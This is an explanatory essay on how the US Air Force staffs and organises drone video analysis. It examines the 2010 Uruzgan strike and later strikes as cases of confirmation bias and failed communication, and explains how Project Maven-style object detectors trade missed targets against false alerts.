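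Analysts can spend longer finding the right recording than watching it. RAND's Navy study repeats a common rule of thumb among analysts that they spend 80 per cent of their time looking for the right data and 20 per cent looking at it. If this is about right, cutting the search to 60 per cent of their time would double the time available for examining material without hiring anyone. The same study found that as little as 5 per cent of the data collected reached the Navy analysts who needed it. For those at sea, much of the difficulty was slow connections to their ships, which extra analysts would not fix.

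### How many people it takes

The Air Force was still filling 56 combat lines in May 2026. With one camera on each, they produce 1,344 hours of video a day, and having one person watch each screen would take 168 eight-hour shifts. If every aircraft sent ten views, as a Reaper with Gorgon Stare could, it would take 1,680 shifts.

Filling one seat around the clock takes more than three people, because people take days off, go on leave and fall ill. RAND's 2012 study gives the official requirement as 30 video analysts for each combat line, in crews of seven, or about 4.3 analysts per seat. In practice, crews usually had three or four people. The table applies these numbers to the 56 lines of 2026.

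| People at work | Eight-hour shifts a day | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| One viewer per aircraft | 168 | 240 |
| 3.5 people per aircraft, the usual practice | 588 | 840 |
| Seven people per aircraft, the official crew | 1,176 | 1,680 |
| One viewer for each of ten views | 1,680 | 2,400 |
| Seven people for each of ten views | 11,760 | 16,800 |

The figure 1,680 appears twice by coincidence, once as employees and once as shifts. The first row understates the number of shifts needed, because few people can watch a screen well for eight hours. RAND cites experiments from the early 1970s in which the best length for a watch was about an hour. Alternating an hour of watching with an hour of other duties would double the first row to 336 shifts.

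Three people at a screen therefore do less watching than the number suggests. In the crews that Drew described, only one analyst had the job of watching continuously and calling out possible threats, while the other two sent alerts by chat and saved important images.

Officials' staffing figures differ largely because they count different people. In The Washington Times (2010), General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said a Predator required 19 analysts. At 4.3 employees per seat, 19 people fill four or five seats, so his figure can fit both Drew's three people at a screen and the official 30 employees. Those 30 belong to a group of 84 that also includes signals analysts, maintenance staff and others.

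Cartwright also said that one Predator with the next generation of sensors would need 2,000 analysts. He may have multiplied the official figure of 30 analysts per camera view by the 65 views expected from the newest camera, which gives 1,950. RAND did a similar calculation for the whole fleet in a 2012 study. The Air Force expected camera views to grow from fewer than 60 to nearly 4,000 by 2015, and 3,900 views at 30 analysts each would need 117,000 people, about a third of the active-duty Air Force.

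RAND rightly called this a "scare number". The calculation assumed that every window cut from a wide picture needed its own full crew, and using the smaller crews that actually worked the video would have roughly halved the result. In 2017 the Air Force's whole analysis network had 5,400 people at 27 sites, according to Hollock. The Air Force evidently did not staff every view this way, so it needed other ways to decide what people would watch.

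### More analysts, or more screens for each

In early 2010 the Air Force had about 4,000 people in its video analysis operation and was adding 2,500 analysts, Drew reported. Hiring is the only remedy that lets people examine more video without examining it less carefully, but it works only if the new analysts know how to interpret video.

Hollock found that imagery analysts spent more than a year learning mainly to interpret still images, then received only a short certification for video. One analyst told his commander that he wanted to be world class but had "too many things" to be an expert on. Video analysts could also spend whole shifts watching an area where nothing significant happened. Hollock proposed making video a separate specialty. She interviewed only four experienced staff about this idea, but her case does not depend much on their opinions because the gap between the training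 and the work is clear from the training programme.

Cartwright thought it was a waste of people to have an analyst stare at a screen for hours to find one target, and called the work "Death TV". One alternative is to give each analyst several screens, as companies that run security cameras do. RAND looked at British experiments in which volunteers watched prison footage for suspicious behaviour, such as a prisoner studying a wall. The volunteers caught every incident with one screen, 83 to 84 per cent with four or nine screens, and 64 per cent or less with 16.

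Giving each analyst four screens would cut the 168 shifts to 42, but going by those results, they would miss about one incident in six. Drone video could be harder to watch than prison footage because the aircraft moves and the scene is less familiar. The experiment's advice to watch only one picture when nothing must be missed still makes sense for a drone protecting soldiers. A commander might accept the misses on a quiet road that nobody plans to use.

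Deptula told Drew that the Air Force would also have to send many feeds straight to ground troops to avoid overwhelming its analysis centres. This gets the video more directly to the people in danger. But soldiers on patrol have other duties besides watching a screen, and if no analyst is also watching, nobody at the centre can correct them when they misread the video.

### Dividing the work as television crews do

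The Air Force looked to television for ways to organise its video. Drew described officials visiting broadcast trucks outside football stadiums, where staff pressed a button whenever a particular player appeared so they could find the clip later. RAND's 2012 study compared drone analysts with the crews of reality television programmes, who also watch many cameras around the clock without knowing what will happen.

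In a television control room, everyone faces a shared wall of screens, and a director moves the mobile cameras to follow events. Others write a running log, which editors later use to find scenes without watching everything again. RAND recommended three corresponding changes for the Air Force:

- A crew would cover an area and all the aircraft over it, with a supervisor in the director's role looking for connections between the pictures.
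- A separate pool of analysts would handle work that could wait and reinforce an area crew when it became busy.
- The supervisor would decide which video needed watching live and which could wait, a process RAND called "PED triage".

An area crew could spot a truck leaving one aircraft's view and entering another's, which a crew assigned to a single aircraft might miss. The arrangement also makes a named person responsible for deciding what goes unwatched. The risk is that if a supervisor wrongly decides a quiet village doesn't need watching, no one will be left to notice the mistake. RAND based these proposals on visits and interviews, and recommended that the Air Force test the control-room layout before adopting it.

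The running log is less useful for finding mistakes. An analyst who searches it for "motorcycle" will find only the motorcycles that somebody noticed and recorded, not those the live watcher missed, so the search makes the log look more complete than it is. A site in Kansas had a better safeguard. It used a household video recorder to replay the feed on a large wall with a delay of 20 to 30 seconds, so when an analyst called out an incident, a colleague could check the interpretation on the replay.

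Work can also move between sites. RAND's Navy study found in simulations that imagery analysts were more productive when a regional or worldwide system assigned tasks to whoever was free than when tasks stayed with the nearest analyst. That makes better use of spare time, but an analyst who knows a valley well may be more likely to notice something odd there than one who is new to it.

### Letting a motion filter choose

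James said that "the machine definitely has to help the analyst" (Budzyna, *ISR chief stresses importance of turning data into information*). In 2010 software could not reliably find trucks or armed men in the video, according to Drew. That year a supplier told The Washington Times that the technology would be feasible within three years. Three years later, RAND's *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)* (Cordova, Millard and colleagues, 2013) recommended software that directs analysts to significant frames. It listed background subtraction, a much simpler technique, among those available in the near term.

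Background subtraction compares each frame with a stored picture of the same scene. The software lines up the two pictures to allow for the aircraft's movement, then subtracts one from the other, which removes whatever has stayed the same, and marks the differences. Because it detects change, it can mark a moving truck without any description of what a truck looks like. For the same reason, it also marks shadows and trees moving in the wind, and a man lying still beside a road can gradually become part of the stored picture.

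Suppose a filter passes 10 per cent of the 1,344 daily hours of video to analysts. They then have 134 hours to watch, or about 17 shifts. Nobody watches the other 1,210 hours, so if the filter discards five important events a day, nobody can catch the mistakes. The analysts' record might still look excellent, because it covers only the video they received.

A unit could test the filter by having people watch a random 2 per cent of the video it discards. This would take about 24 hours of viewing a day, or three shifts, and would find on average one missed event every ten days. Though slow, the test would let the unit estimate how many events the filter misses. Software that recognises objects needs the same kind of check.

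### Flying less

The Air Force could also collect less video. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Performance Audit of Department of Defense Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (2012) criticised the Pentagon for measuring demand by the number of requests it could not meet. Commanders always want to see more, so there will always be unmet requests. When Cartwright complained in 2010 that he could not find enough analysts, he also said the commander in Afghanistan was reporting an 800 per cent shortfall in surveillance.

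The committee wanted commanders to rank their requests. It also wanted the Air Force to stop defining its needs in combat lines, which measure time in the air rather than what the aircraft contribute. It preferred the Army's new method, which started with what a brigade needed to know. The Army had concluded that an average brigade needed one system to watch a broad area all day, three to follow particular situations, and one available six hours a day to watch over operations.

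Cancelling flights is the most sensible remedy when nobody has a good reason to request them. It also means deciding before take-off what will go unseen, when a commander can discuss the choice openly. But a cancelled flight leaves no recording, so if the choice was wrong, nobody can go back and look, as they could with unwatched video.

The Air Force has had trouble judging which flights were worthwhile. *Assessing the Value of Intelligence Collected by U.S. Air Force Airborne Intelligence* (Tingstad, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2021) found that many units did not regularly assess their surveillance, and that those that did tended to count hours rather than assess quality. Their databases were not designed for reviewing how well past surveillance had served its purpose, and analysts often got no feedback from the people who used their work.

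This lack of feedback weakens every remedy. Somebody may complain if an analyst reports a truck that turns out to be harmless, but if nobody watches the video of a bomb being buried, the omission may be discovered only if the bomb explodes and someone searches the recording. A unit that counts only hours flown and reports sent would record the day it missed the burial as a success.

### Whether the overload persists in 2026

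Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's combat squadrons, once gave 60 combat lines as the standard, and the 56 of 2026 are only slightly fewer. The loss of so many Reapers had therefore done little by May to reduce the hours available for filming. The number of lines does not measure how many analysts are working or how much of the video they examine, and there is little direct evidence on either for 2025 and 2026.

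If staffing is still close to its 2017 level of 5,400 people, the Air Force should have enough to watch its ordinary video live. The usual crews need about 840 video analysts, so the margin is large even though some of the 5,400 do other jobs. Analysts probably still have more recorded video than they can search, unless software now does most of the searching. At full output, 56 cameras add 56 years of video to the archive every year, and watching all of it a second time at normal speed would take another 168 shifts a day.

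The Reaper's replacement could make live video the problem again. The Air Force wants a cheaper, more expendable aircraft, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026), and it could afford more of them. If it had 500, each filming for four hours a day with a single camera, they would produce 2,000 hours of video a day, about 50% more than the 56 lines. The Air Force would be unlikely to fly so many every day in peacetime, but it might in a war, when analysts would have the least time to decide what to leave unwatched.

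## Why many watchers can share one mistake: the Uruzgan strike of 2010

Even when enough people are watching the video, they can all misread it. On 21 February 2010, the Predator crew in Nevada, screeners in Florida and officers at two bases in Afghanistan were all watching the same three vehicles in Uruzgan. After nearly four hours, two Army helicopters destroyed the vehicles. The civilians inside included students, shopkeepers, men looking for work in Iran and families on their way to see relatives or a doctor.

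The number of dead is still uncertain. Village elders named 23 people and the Army made 23 compensation payments for deaths, but American investigators counted 15 or 16. The Stars and Stripes article *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* put the figure at about two dozen. Twelve survivors needed hospital treatment.

Few drone missions have left such a full public record. Major General Timothy McHale's investigation of the strike for the Army produced a file of more than 2,000 pages. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the official transcript of what the crew said to each other and over the radio in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. The geographer Derek Gregory drew on both for a series of essays on his blog, Geographical Imaginations, beginning with *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. The military has not released the Predator's video or the full log of typed messages,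 so outsiders cannot check what was visible on the screens.

### Common ground and confirmation bias

Klein and his colleagues wanted a team to have common ground, or shared knowledge, which people have to maintain as they talk. *Grounding in Communication* (1991), by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, explains how they do it. A speaker looks for signs that the listener has understood, such as a nod or a sensible answer, and tries again if they are missing. Typed chat provides fewer of these signs than face-to-face conversation. If a third person relays the message, the original writer may get none.

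Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief, and to interpret unclear evidence as fitting it. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told volunteers that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, which they had to discover by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12. These sets followed the rule, which was only that the numbers had to increase. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown the volunteers that their guess was wrong.

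Extra watchers help against such mistakes only if they judge independently. Suppose each of four teams would mistake a civilian convoy for a hostile one in one case out of 5. If their mistakes are unrelated, all four will be wrong in one case out of 625. If three of the teams adopt the opinion of the first, all four will be wrong in one case out of 5, which is no better than having one team.

### Who was watching, and from where

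| Who | Where | What they could see | Whom they could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator crew | Creech, Nevada | The best available video | Air controller by radio; screeners and Kandahar by chat |
| Screeners | Hurlburt Field, Florida | The same video in poorer quality | Predator crew and Kandahar by chat |
| Ground commander and air controller | Khod, the village they had come to search | No video and no chat | Aircraft by radio; Kandahar by satellite |
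| Special forces headquarters | Kandahar | Video and chat | Predator crew by chat; ground commander by satellite, with difficulty |
| Next headquarters up | Bagram | Video | Kandahar by telephone |
| Helicopter crews | Tarin Kowt, then in the air | No Predator video | Air controller by radio |

The ground commander had left his video receiver behind because it was awkward to use on the team's small vehicles and he knew that analysts were watching on much better screens. The Predator crew did not know he was without it, and at one point guessed that the controller had an intermittent picture. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)*, the picture might not have helped much, but the receiver would also have given the commander access to the chat rooms, where he could have read the screeners' messages himself.

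Everyone watching the Predator's video also depended on the same camera. The sensor operator kept it mostly on the leading pickup, whose passengers were all men. The women and children were in the other two vehicles, which were often partly or completely out of the picture. Infrared video at night showed people as warm shapes, and the camera was not good enough to distinguish men from women. The screeners' supervisor added more screeners in Florida that night, but they could not correct for any of these problems.

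### A judgement before the evidence

The special forces team landed near Khod at about three in the morning with some 50 Afghan police and soldiers. They had come to look for a bomb workshop but had to wait until daylight to begin. They overheard Taliban fighters on the radio calling for others to gather and attack.

At 04:54 the crew of an AC-130, a large gunship supporting the team, reported three vehicles five or six kilometres to the north. The controller replied that the vehicles were "bad" and that they would have to work on getting enough evidence to attack. Holder (2021) points out in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, a report for the campaign group Article 36, that nothing connected the vehicles with the radio messages except that both were in the area. The Predator's crew found the first vehicle on camera at 05:09. They therefore joined a search for weapons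 among people whom the controller had already called hostile.

The Predator's pilot soon told the controller that the people were "moving tactically". The screeners described the same scene as adult males standing and sitting. The pilot's description had more serious consequences, because under the rules of engagement tactical manoeuvring could count as a sign of hostile intent. The commander heard the pilot's interpretation but not the plainer description.

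When the sensor operator could not make out any rifles, the pilot suggested that the men were hiding them under their clothes. The crew treated both seeing a rifle and not seeing one as signs of the Taliban, but they cannot both be. Suppose that 90 per cent of Taliban groups and 60 per cent of civilian groups in the area would show a rifle during a long watch. A crew that starts with even odds should raise its estimate that the group is Taliban to 60 per cent if it sees a rifle and lower it to 20 per cent if it does not. McHale found that observers had positively identified only three weapons in more than three and a half hours, and searchers found no weapons in the wreckage.

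### How "children" became "possible children"

At 05:36 the screeners typed that at least one child was near one of the cars. A minute later they reported the child helping men load it, and at 05:38 they reported two children. The mission intelligence coordinator read these messages aloud to the crew. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The pilot then radioed the controller that the screeners were reporting a possible rifle and "two possible children".

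The screeners had not written "possible" about the children, judging by the messages that a sergeant later read into McHale's record. The sergeant maintained that all the calls before the attack had been described as "possible", and it is hard to be certain without the full chat log. But the pilot told McHale that when the crew were unsure about a screener's call, they passed it on as a possibility.

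That is reasonable if the listener knows who has the doubt. The controller would have thought the screeners were unsure, when they had apparently made a firm call and the crew disagreed with it. He never learned of this disagreement, though it was a good reason to look again.

At 05:40 the screeners reported a man helping a child into the car. A minute later, after what looked like a struggle in the back of the pickup, the pilot told the controller that the crew had seen the "potential use of human shields". He had not asked the screeners about it. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, Gregory cannot tell whether the two reports describe the same event. In either case, the commander received a report of a possible war crime based on an unclear movement.

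The children came up again at 07:38, when the pilot reported 21 men, no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether they were toddlers or teenagers. The sensor operator estimated their age at about 12 without consulting the screeners, the pilot passed on "early teens", and the screeners then agreed that they were adolescents. The controller replied that a child of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous. Holder observes that only the description had changed in those two minutes, not anything on the ground. The screeners' agreement was weak confirmation because the crew had already supplied the answer.

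The transcript shows that the pilot mentioned children to the controller at least twice, but each time in words that made them easier to discount. The Los Angeles Times summarised McHale as saying, more simply, that the crew led the commander to believe the vehicles contained only armed insurgents.

### Dawn prayer

At 06:17 the travellers stopped, got out and prayed. Observant Muslims pray at dawn every day, but the crew took the prayer as something the Taliban do, and the coordinator said the group was about to do something "nefarious".

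The primary screener later told McHale that her training taught her to find prayer suspicious because fighters pray before an attack. The military lawyer at Kandahar heard about the prayer along with the same explanation. But a shopkeeper facing a dangerous journey is about as likely to pray at dawn as a fighter, so the prayer should not have changed anyone's estimate of whether these people were fighters. More screeners with the same training would probably have made the same mistake.

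### A precaution that became an emergency

At about 05:40 the ground commander asked Kandahar to declare an "AirTIC". TIC stands for "troops in contact", meaning that soldiers are exchanging fire with an enemy, and declaring one brings aircraft quickly. Special forces used the AirTIC informally to bring aircraft nearby in case fighting started. Official doctrine did not include it, and McHale called it improper.

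The request was only a precaution, but it passed through several headquarters, and at 06:01 the helicopters' base logged it as a request to cover troops in contact (TIC). The crews did not learn that it was precautionary, so they thought that soldiers they knew were in a fight and might be overrun. On the way, their lieutenant described trucks with heavy weapons, although nobody watching the vehicles had identified any.

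Two F-15 fighter jets also answered the call and flew over at around 06:50. This annoyed the ground commander, who had wanted helicopters. The vehicles then turned west, away from Khod. The commander believed the jets' noise had alerted them, so he could interpret even their turning away as an enemy response.

### Approaching or leaving

At 07:08 the controller suggested that the vehicles were either trying to get round the side of his force ("flanking") or avoiding it. Two minutes later the primary screener typed that they seemed to be leaving the area. The coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell. The screener then wrote that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking, and the coordinator answered that the jets had frightened them.

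The crew did not pass her assessment to the controller. The coordinator mentioned the possibility to the crew at 07:19 but did not say that it came from the screeners. The pilot later told McHale that continuing to consider an attack was the "most conservative" choice because it protected the soldiers, whereas a member of McHale's team had assumed that the conservative choice was not to fire.

The distances supported the screener, since all three estimates for the time around the attack show that the vehicles had moved farther from Khod. One of McHale's investigators put them about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the gunship found them and 15 kilometres away when the helicopters attacked. Holder puts them 21 kilometres away at the time of the attack, and a sergeant at Kandahar measured 12.8 kilometres on a map shortly before it.

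People still disagreed about how soon the vehicles could arrive. The ground commander thought 15 to 20 minutes, while one of the helicopter pilots thought about three hours. To cover even 12.8 kilometres in 20 minutes, the vehicles would have needed to average 38 kilometres an hour in a straight line. They had rarely exceeded 16 kilometres an hour on those mountain tracks, though they had recently sped up.

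### The officers who could have corrected it

The special forces headquarters at Kandahar had the video on a giant screen. The officer in charge overnight had been in the job for three weeks and had little training for it. His three senior officers were asleep, and he later said he had not thought it necessary to wake anyone. He watched and acknowledged reports, but made no entries in the mission log for two hours after 05:36.

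His more experienced replacement arrived at 07:35, noticed that the vehicles were moving away, and fetched the lawyer. The lawyer reached the operations room shortly after 08:00 and asked how far the vehicles were from the troops. He saw no hostile act or intent in the video. He also reasoned that anyone who looked like a child in such a poor picture must be quite young. He recommended a show of force instead of an attack.

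At 08:20 Colonel Gus Benton telephoned from Bagram and pressed Kandahar's commander for a strike. Benton's staff had told him that troops were in contact, and he thought the vehicles were still approaching Khod. He had missed an icon on the video that showed their direction. After the call, Kandahar's commander heard his own staff's view and decided to send different helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

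The ground commander at Khod knew nothing of this plan. His satellite radio was probably switched off to save its batteries. To reach him, Kandahar would have had to send a chat message to the Predator crew, who would radio the controller, who would ask the commander to turn on a satellite phone. The commander said he had reported his intention to attack between 08:20 and 08:30. The day officer at Kandahar said they would have stopped the attack if they had heard about it. McHale could not settle the matter because the available records of the commander's reports ended at 06:50.

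The helicopters received clearance to fire at 08:43 and struck three minutes later. Somebody watching the survivors reported women within six minutes, and somebody reported children within 25.

So the watchers did not all share the mistake. The screeners, the lawyer and the day officer at Kandahar doubted that the vehicles were attacking. But the ground commander heard from people who shared his belief, and none of the doubts reached him in a form he could use.

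### Weighing the explanations

McHale put much of the blame on the Predator crew. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quoted him calling their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". One of his investigators counted 19 passages in which the crew seemed inclined to confirm a target and 13 in which they altered the screeners' assessments. The crew's commanding officer replied that the controller had wanted an attack before the Predator arrived. Brigadier General Robert Otto, who reviewed the case for the Air Force, found no improper bias towards attacking but admitted that the crew's communications had been faulty. The transcript supports McHale on how the crew handled the screeners' messages, and the commanding officer on who first called the vehicles hostile.

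The main screener worked for a private contractor, and a military lawyer, Major Keric Clanahan, later argued that the decision to attack had rested largely on her analysis. Gregory rejects this, and the record supports him, because her warnings about the vehicles' direction did not reach the controller. Her employment did affect how she worked. She told McHale that she had to be completely sure of an assessment, because the Air Force could complain to her employer if she was wrong. This pressure could make a screener slow to report a possible rifle, but also slow to challenge a military crew. She challenged this crew anyway, and a uniformed screener would have had the same limited channels for raising concerns.

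In January 2011 Thom Shanker and Matt Richtel reported in *The New York Times* that Air Force and Army officials also blamed information overload. The officials thought that the reports of children had been lost among the dozens of radio and chat exchanges the crew was following along with the video. But the crew did notice the most important messages. They read out the first reports of children within about a minute and argued about them, and the coordinator answered the screener who thought that the vehicles were leaving. Overload might explain why nobody returned to these doubts later, but the crew had time during the night for several long discussions about the make of the cars.

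McHale also blamed the command posts. According to his findings, published by DVIDS, the military's media service, higher headquarters had failed to give the commander the evidence that the vehicles were not a threat. The best support for this is the shift change at Kandahar, where the headquarters reached a much more accurate view from the same video less than an hour after a better-prepared officer took over. It might have done so in time if somebody had woken a senior officer at 05:45. But the link to Khod would still have been poor, and Benton shows that a senior officer could also make the situation worse.

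Gregory's own explanation is that the controller, the gunship's crew, the Predator crew and the commander built the story of a Taliban attack together, each responding to what the others said. The overheard radio messages seemed to match the vehicles' movements, and each match made the next one easier to believe. This explains why they took such different events as a missing rifle, a prayer and a turn to the west as evidence for the story. It also fits the fact that much of the doubt came from people outside the radio conversation. Benton is an exception, though his staff had passed him a version of the same story.

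Holder argues that the rules encouraged the mistake. American forces could attack in response to an "imminent" threat, which the rules said did not have to be immediate. In his view, the crew and the controller concentrated on finding what the rules required, such as weapons, adult men and tactical movement, and stopped asking who the people were. McHale found that the strike complied with the rules of engagement but went against the intent of a directive on reducing civilian deaths. A stricter rule on distance might have prevented the strike, but it would have been less useful to a commander who thought the vehicles were 15 minutes away.

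The early label and the shared story seem to explain the misreading best. The crew's editing and the failures at Kandahar explain why nobody corrected it, and the rules allowed the commander to act on it. These are judgements about one night, however, and better evidence could change them:

- The complete chat log would show how often the crew passed on calls of weapons and calls of children. If overload was the main problem, they should have lost both kinds about equally, and mostly at busy moments.
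- Other crews could watch the same video, half of them after hearing that the vehicles were "bad". If the label made little difference, the character and training of the original crew would matter more.
- Transcripts of missions that ended without an attack would show whether crews often talk like this. Investigators mostly study disasters, so they cannot easily tell a cause from a habit.

### Two other strikes

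On 6 April 2011 a Predator's missile killed two Americans, Marine Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and Navy medic Benjamin Rast, during a firefight in Sangin, in southern Afghanistan. Other Marines had mistaken them for Taliban. That autumn the *Los Angeles Times* reported on the Pentagon's investigation, which found that analysts in Indiana had doubted who the figures on the screen were and had noticed that they were firing away from the other Marines. Neither the Marines who wanted the strike nor the drone's crew knew of these doubts. The investigators thought the analysts should have pressed their point until the crew accepted or rejected it.

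A crew can apparently make such a mistake without spending hours building a shared story, since the one at Sangin developed within a short fight. Prejudice about Afghan civilians also cannot explain the deaths of two Americans there. In both strikes, analysts had doubts but no reliable way to get them to the people deciding on the attack.

The strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 was different, because the people directing it had their own live video. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the military expected another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. It followed a car of that description for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers that observers took for explosives probably held water. A missile from a Reaper killed ten civilians, including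 seven children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, attributed the Kabul strike to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. He found that the video showed a child near the target about two minutes before the attack, but that a viewer who wasn't looking for a child could easily miss one. He concluded that nobody had broken the laws of war and called for changes in how the military handles strikes (Everstine, *Review Of Kabul Airstrike Calls For Targeting Process Changes*).

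The Kabul strike is stronger evidence for confirmation bias as a general explanation, because it happened 11 years later with different people and involved no sleeping officers or missing receiver. Giving the ground commander at Khod a screen might have achieved little if he had looked at it with the same expectation. The Kabul strike also supports Holder's point that a strike can kill only civilians and still be lawful.

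### What changed afterwards

After Uruzgan, the US Air Force (2010) emphasised that its drone had fired no weapons, though its chief of staff acknowledged mistakes. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded Army officers. McHale thought the term "military-age male", which the crew had used throughout, implied hostility, and McChrystal accepted his proposal to ban it. The journalist Nick Turse reported in 2013 that the term was still in use.

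Other changes dealt more directly with how people interpret video. In November 2011 a directive required forces in Afghanistan to presume that every Afghan was a civilian unless the evidence showed otherwise. A 2012 Army handbook warned that words such as "flanking" can suggest an intention that nobody has established. These were sensible corrections, but the directive applied only to the war in Afghanistan, where NATO's combat mission ended in 2014.

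After the Kabul strike, Said recommended better sharing of information, another check for civilians before a strike, and measures against confirmation bias. One of his ideas was a "red team", people whose job is to question the target's identity. The lawyer at Kandahar did much the same in 2010 and reached the right answer, but the attack went ahead because that answer never got to Khod. A red team therefore needs a direct way to reach whoever can stop the strike, and enough time to do so.

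In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan included measures against misidentification and confirmation bias, and it created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support them. Congress then wrote the centre into law. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, was moving to close the centre and the office responsible for the policy. The Pentagon could cut staff at both, but abolishing the centre would require another law. No public evaluation appears to show how much of the plan was still in use by 2026, or whether a screener who disagrees with a Reaper crew can now speak directly to the commander.

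## Software that searches the video: Project Maven and human review

The people watching the vehicles in Uruzgan influenced one another by radio and chat. Software that marks vehicles in the video isn't affected by such conversations, so it could in principle provide an independent check. It also doesn't tire, and it can search recordings that analysts don't have time to watch. The benefit depends on how often the software is wrong and how well people check what it marks.

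Project Maven is the Pentagon's best-known attempt to build such software. It started in 2017 with drone footage, and by 2026 the name also covered a much larger targeting system.

### How an object detector works

An object detector is a program that finds certain kinds of object in a picture and draws a box around each one. Its developers train it on examples rather than writing down what a truck looks like. They collect thousands of video frames and have people draw and label a box around every truck. A neural network, which is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, then predicts the boxes for the same frames. The training software compares each prediction with the human labels, adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The developers then test the network on labelled frames they kept out of the training.

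On new video, the detector proposes many boxes and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. It removes duplicate boxes for the same object, then displays the remaining boxes that score above a threshold. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms, as it does for an operator deciding whether to report a rifle.

A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80 per cent chance that the box is right only if the developers have checked that about 80 per cent of boxes with that score are correct. Even then, the result applies only to similar pictures. A network trained on trucks in a desert can give high scores to the wrong objects in snow.

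Small objects are harder to find and to mark accurately. Developers commonly count a box as correct if the area it shares with the human-drawn box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. If the detector places a box three pixels too far right and three too low, the ratio for a truck that fills a square of 100 pixels by 100 is 0.89, which passes easily. For a truck that fills 10 by 10, the same error gives a ratio of 0.32, and the truck counts as missed.

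An ordinary drone camera records 1,800 frames a minute, so a detector that drew one false box in every hundred frames would produce 18 a minute. Developers therefore program the software to link boxes from successive frames and raise an alert only if the object persists. This removes brief errors, but a bush that looks like a truck in one frame will probably look like one in the next and still trigger an alert.

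### Ten vehicles among 10,000

Two measures describe a detector's mistakes:

Precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

Recall = objects of interest found ÷ all objects of interest

Recall is another name for the hit rate. Precision, which reviewers can use to judge how far to trust an alert, depends heavily on how rare the objects are.

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass under a camera and ten of them are of interest. The software flags 90 per cent of those ten, which gives nine correct alerts and one miss. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,990, which gives about 100 false alerts. The reviewer therefore gets about 109 alerts, and only about one in 12 is correct. Most alerts are false even at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent because ordinary vehicles outnumber the interesting ones by 999 to one.

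The first row of the table shows this case. The other two use invented figures to illustrate what a higher threshold might do.

| Threshold | Found | Missed | False alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1 | 100 | 8% | 90% |
| Medium | 7 | 3 | 10 | 41% | 70% |
| High | 5 | 5 | 1 | 83% | 50% |

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake would cost.

Precision measured in one place may not apply where targets are rarer or more common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were of interest, the same software at the low threshold would give 900 correct alerts and 90 false ones, a precision of 91 per cent. A detector can therefore have high precision in an exercise full of tanks and still produce mostly false alerts over a town.

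### What the reviewer sees, and what nobody sees

Even at a precision of 8 per cent, the software saves a lot of work. At one minute per vehicle, checking 109 alerts takes less than two hours, compared with 167 hours for all 10,000 vehicles.

The software may also make the reviewer more attentive, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) reports that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. The software raises the share of interesting vehicles among those the reviewer sees from 0.1 per cent to about 8 per cent.

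A list of vehicles that a human has reviewed can still contain many errors, because reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer accepts eight of the nine correct alerts and only five of the 100 false ones, the final list has 13 vehicles, five of them wrong. A reviewer who trusts the software more might accept the same eight correct alerts and 20 false ones, producing a list of 28 vehicles, 20 of them wrong.

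If the reviewer sees only the alerts, human review can raise precision by removing false alarms, but it cannot raise recall, because the reviewer never sees the vehicles of interest that the software missed.

Random checks of rejected video, the test suggested earlier for a motion filter, would be slow here because a 2 per cent sample would have only a one-in-50 chance of including the missed vehicle. Testing the detector on video in which people have already marked every object is much quicker. Cordova and colleagues recommended standard tests of this kind in 2013 and advised developers to focus on specific targets and environments.

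A short clip can also leave out context the reviewer needs. It may show a van near a raid but not the olive press the van left an hour earlier. The detector may correctly identify the van, but it isn't trained to work out why the van is there.

### From drone footage to a targeting system

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven with a memorandum on 26 April 2017 to deal with the volume of drone video. Its first task was to automate some of the processing, exploitation and dissemination of video from small and medium-altitude drones in the war against Islamic State. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, said that summer that the team wanted software to detect 38 classes of object.

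The military first used Maven's models in a war zone in December 2017. Marcus Weisgerber reported in *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) that they worked with the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone, and that the team planned to extend them to the Predator and Reaper by the next summer. Evidence about Maven therefore does not always apply to Reaper video.

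Google was an early partner in Project Maven. More than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter opposing the work, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew its contract. Google had described the flagging of images as non-offensive. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of *Project Maven* (2026), disputes this in an interview republished by techyes. She found that many of the officers she interviewed wanted to save American lives and reduce civilian harm, but also intended the software for targeting. The two aims are compatible, since the military can use the same box around a truck to warn a convoy or to start an attack.

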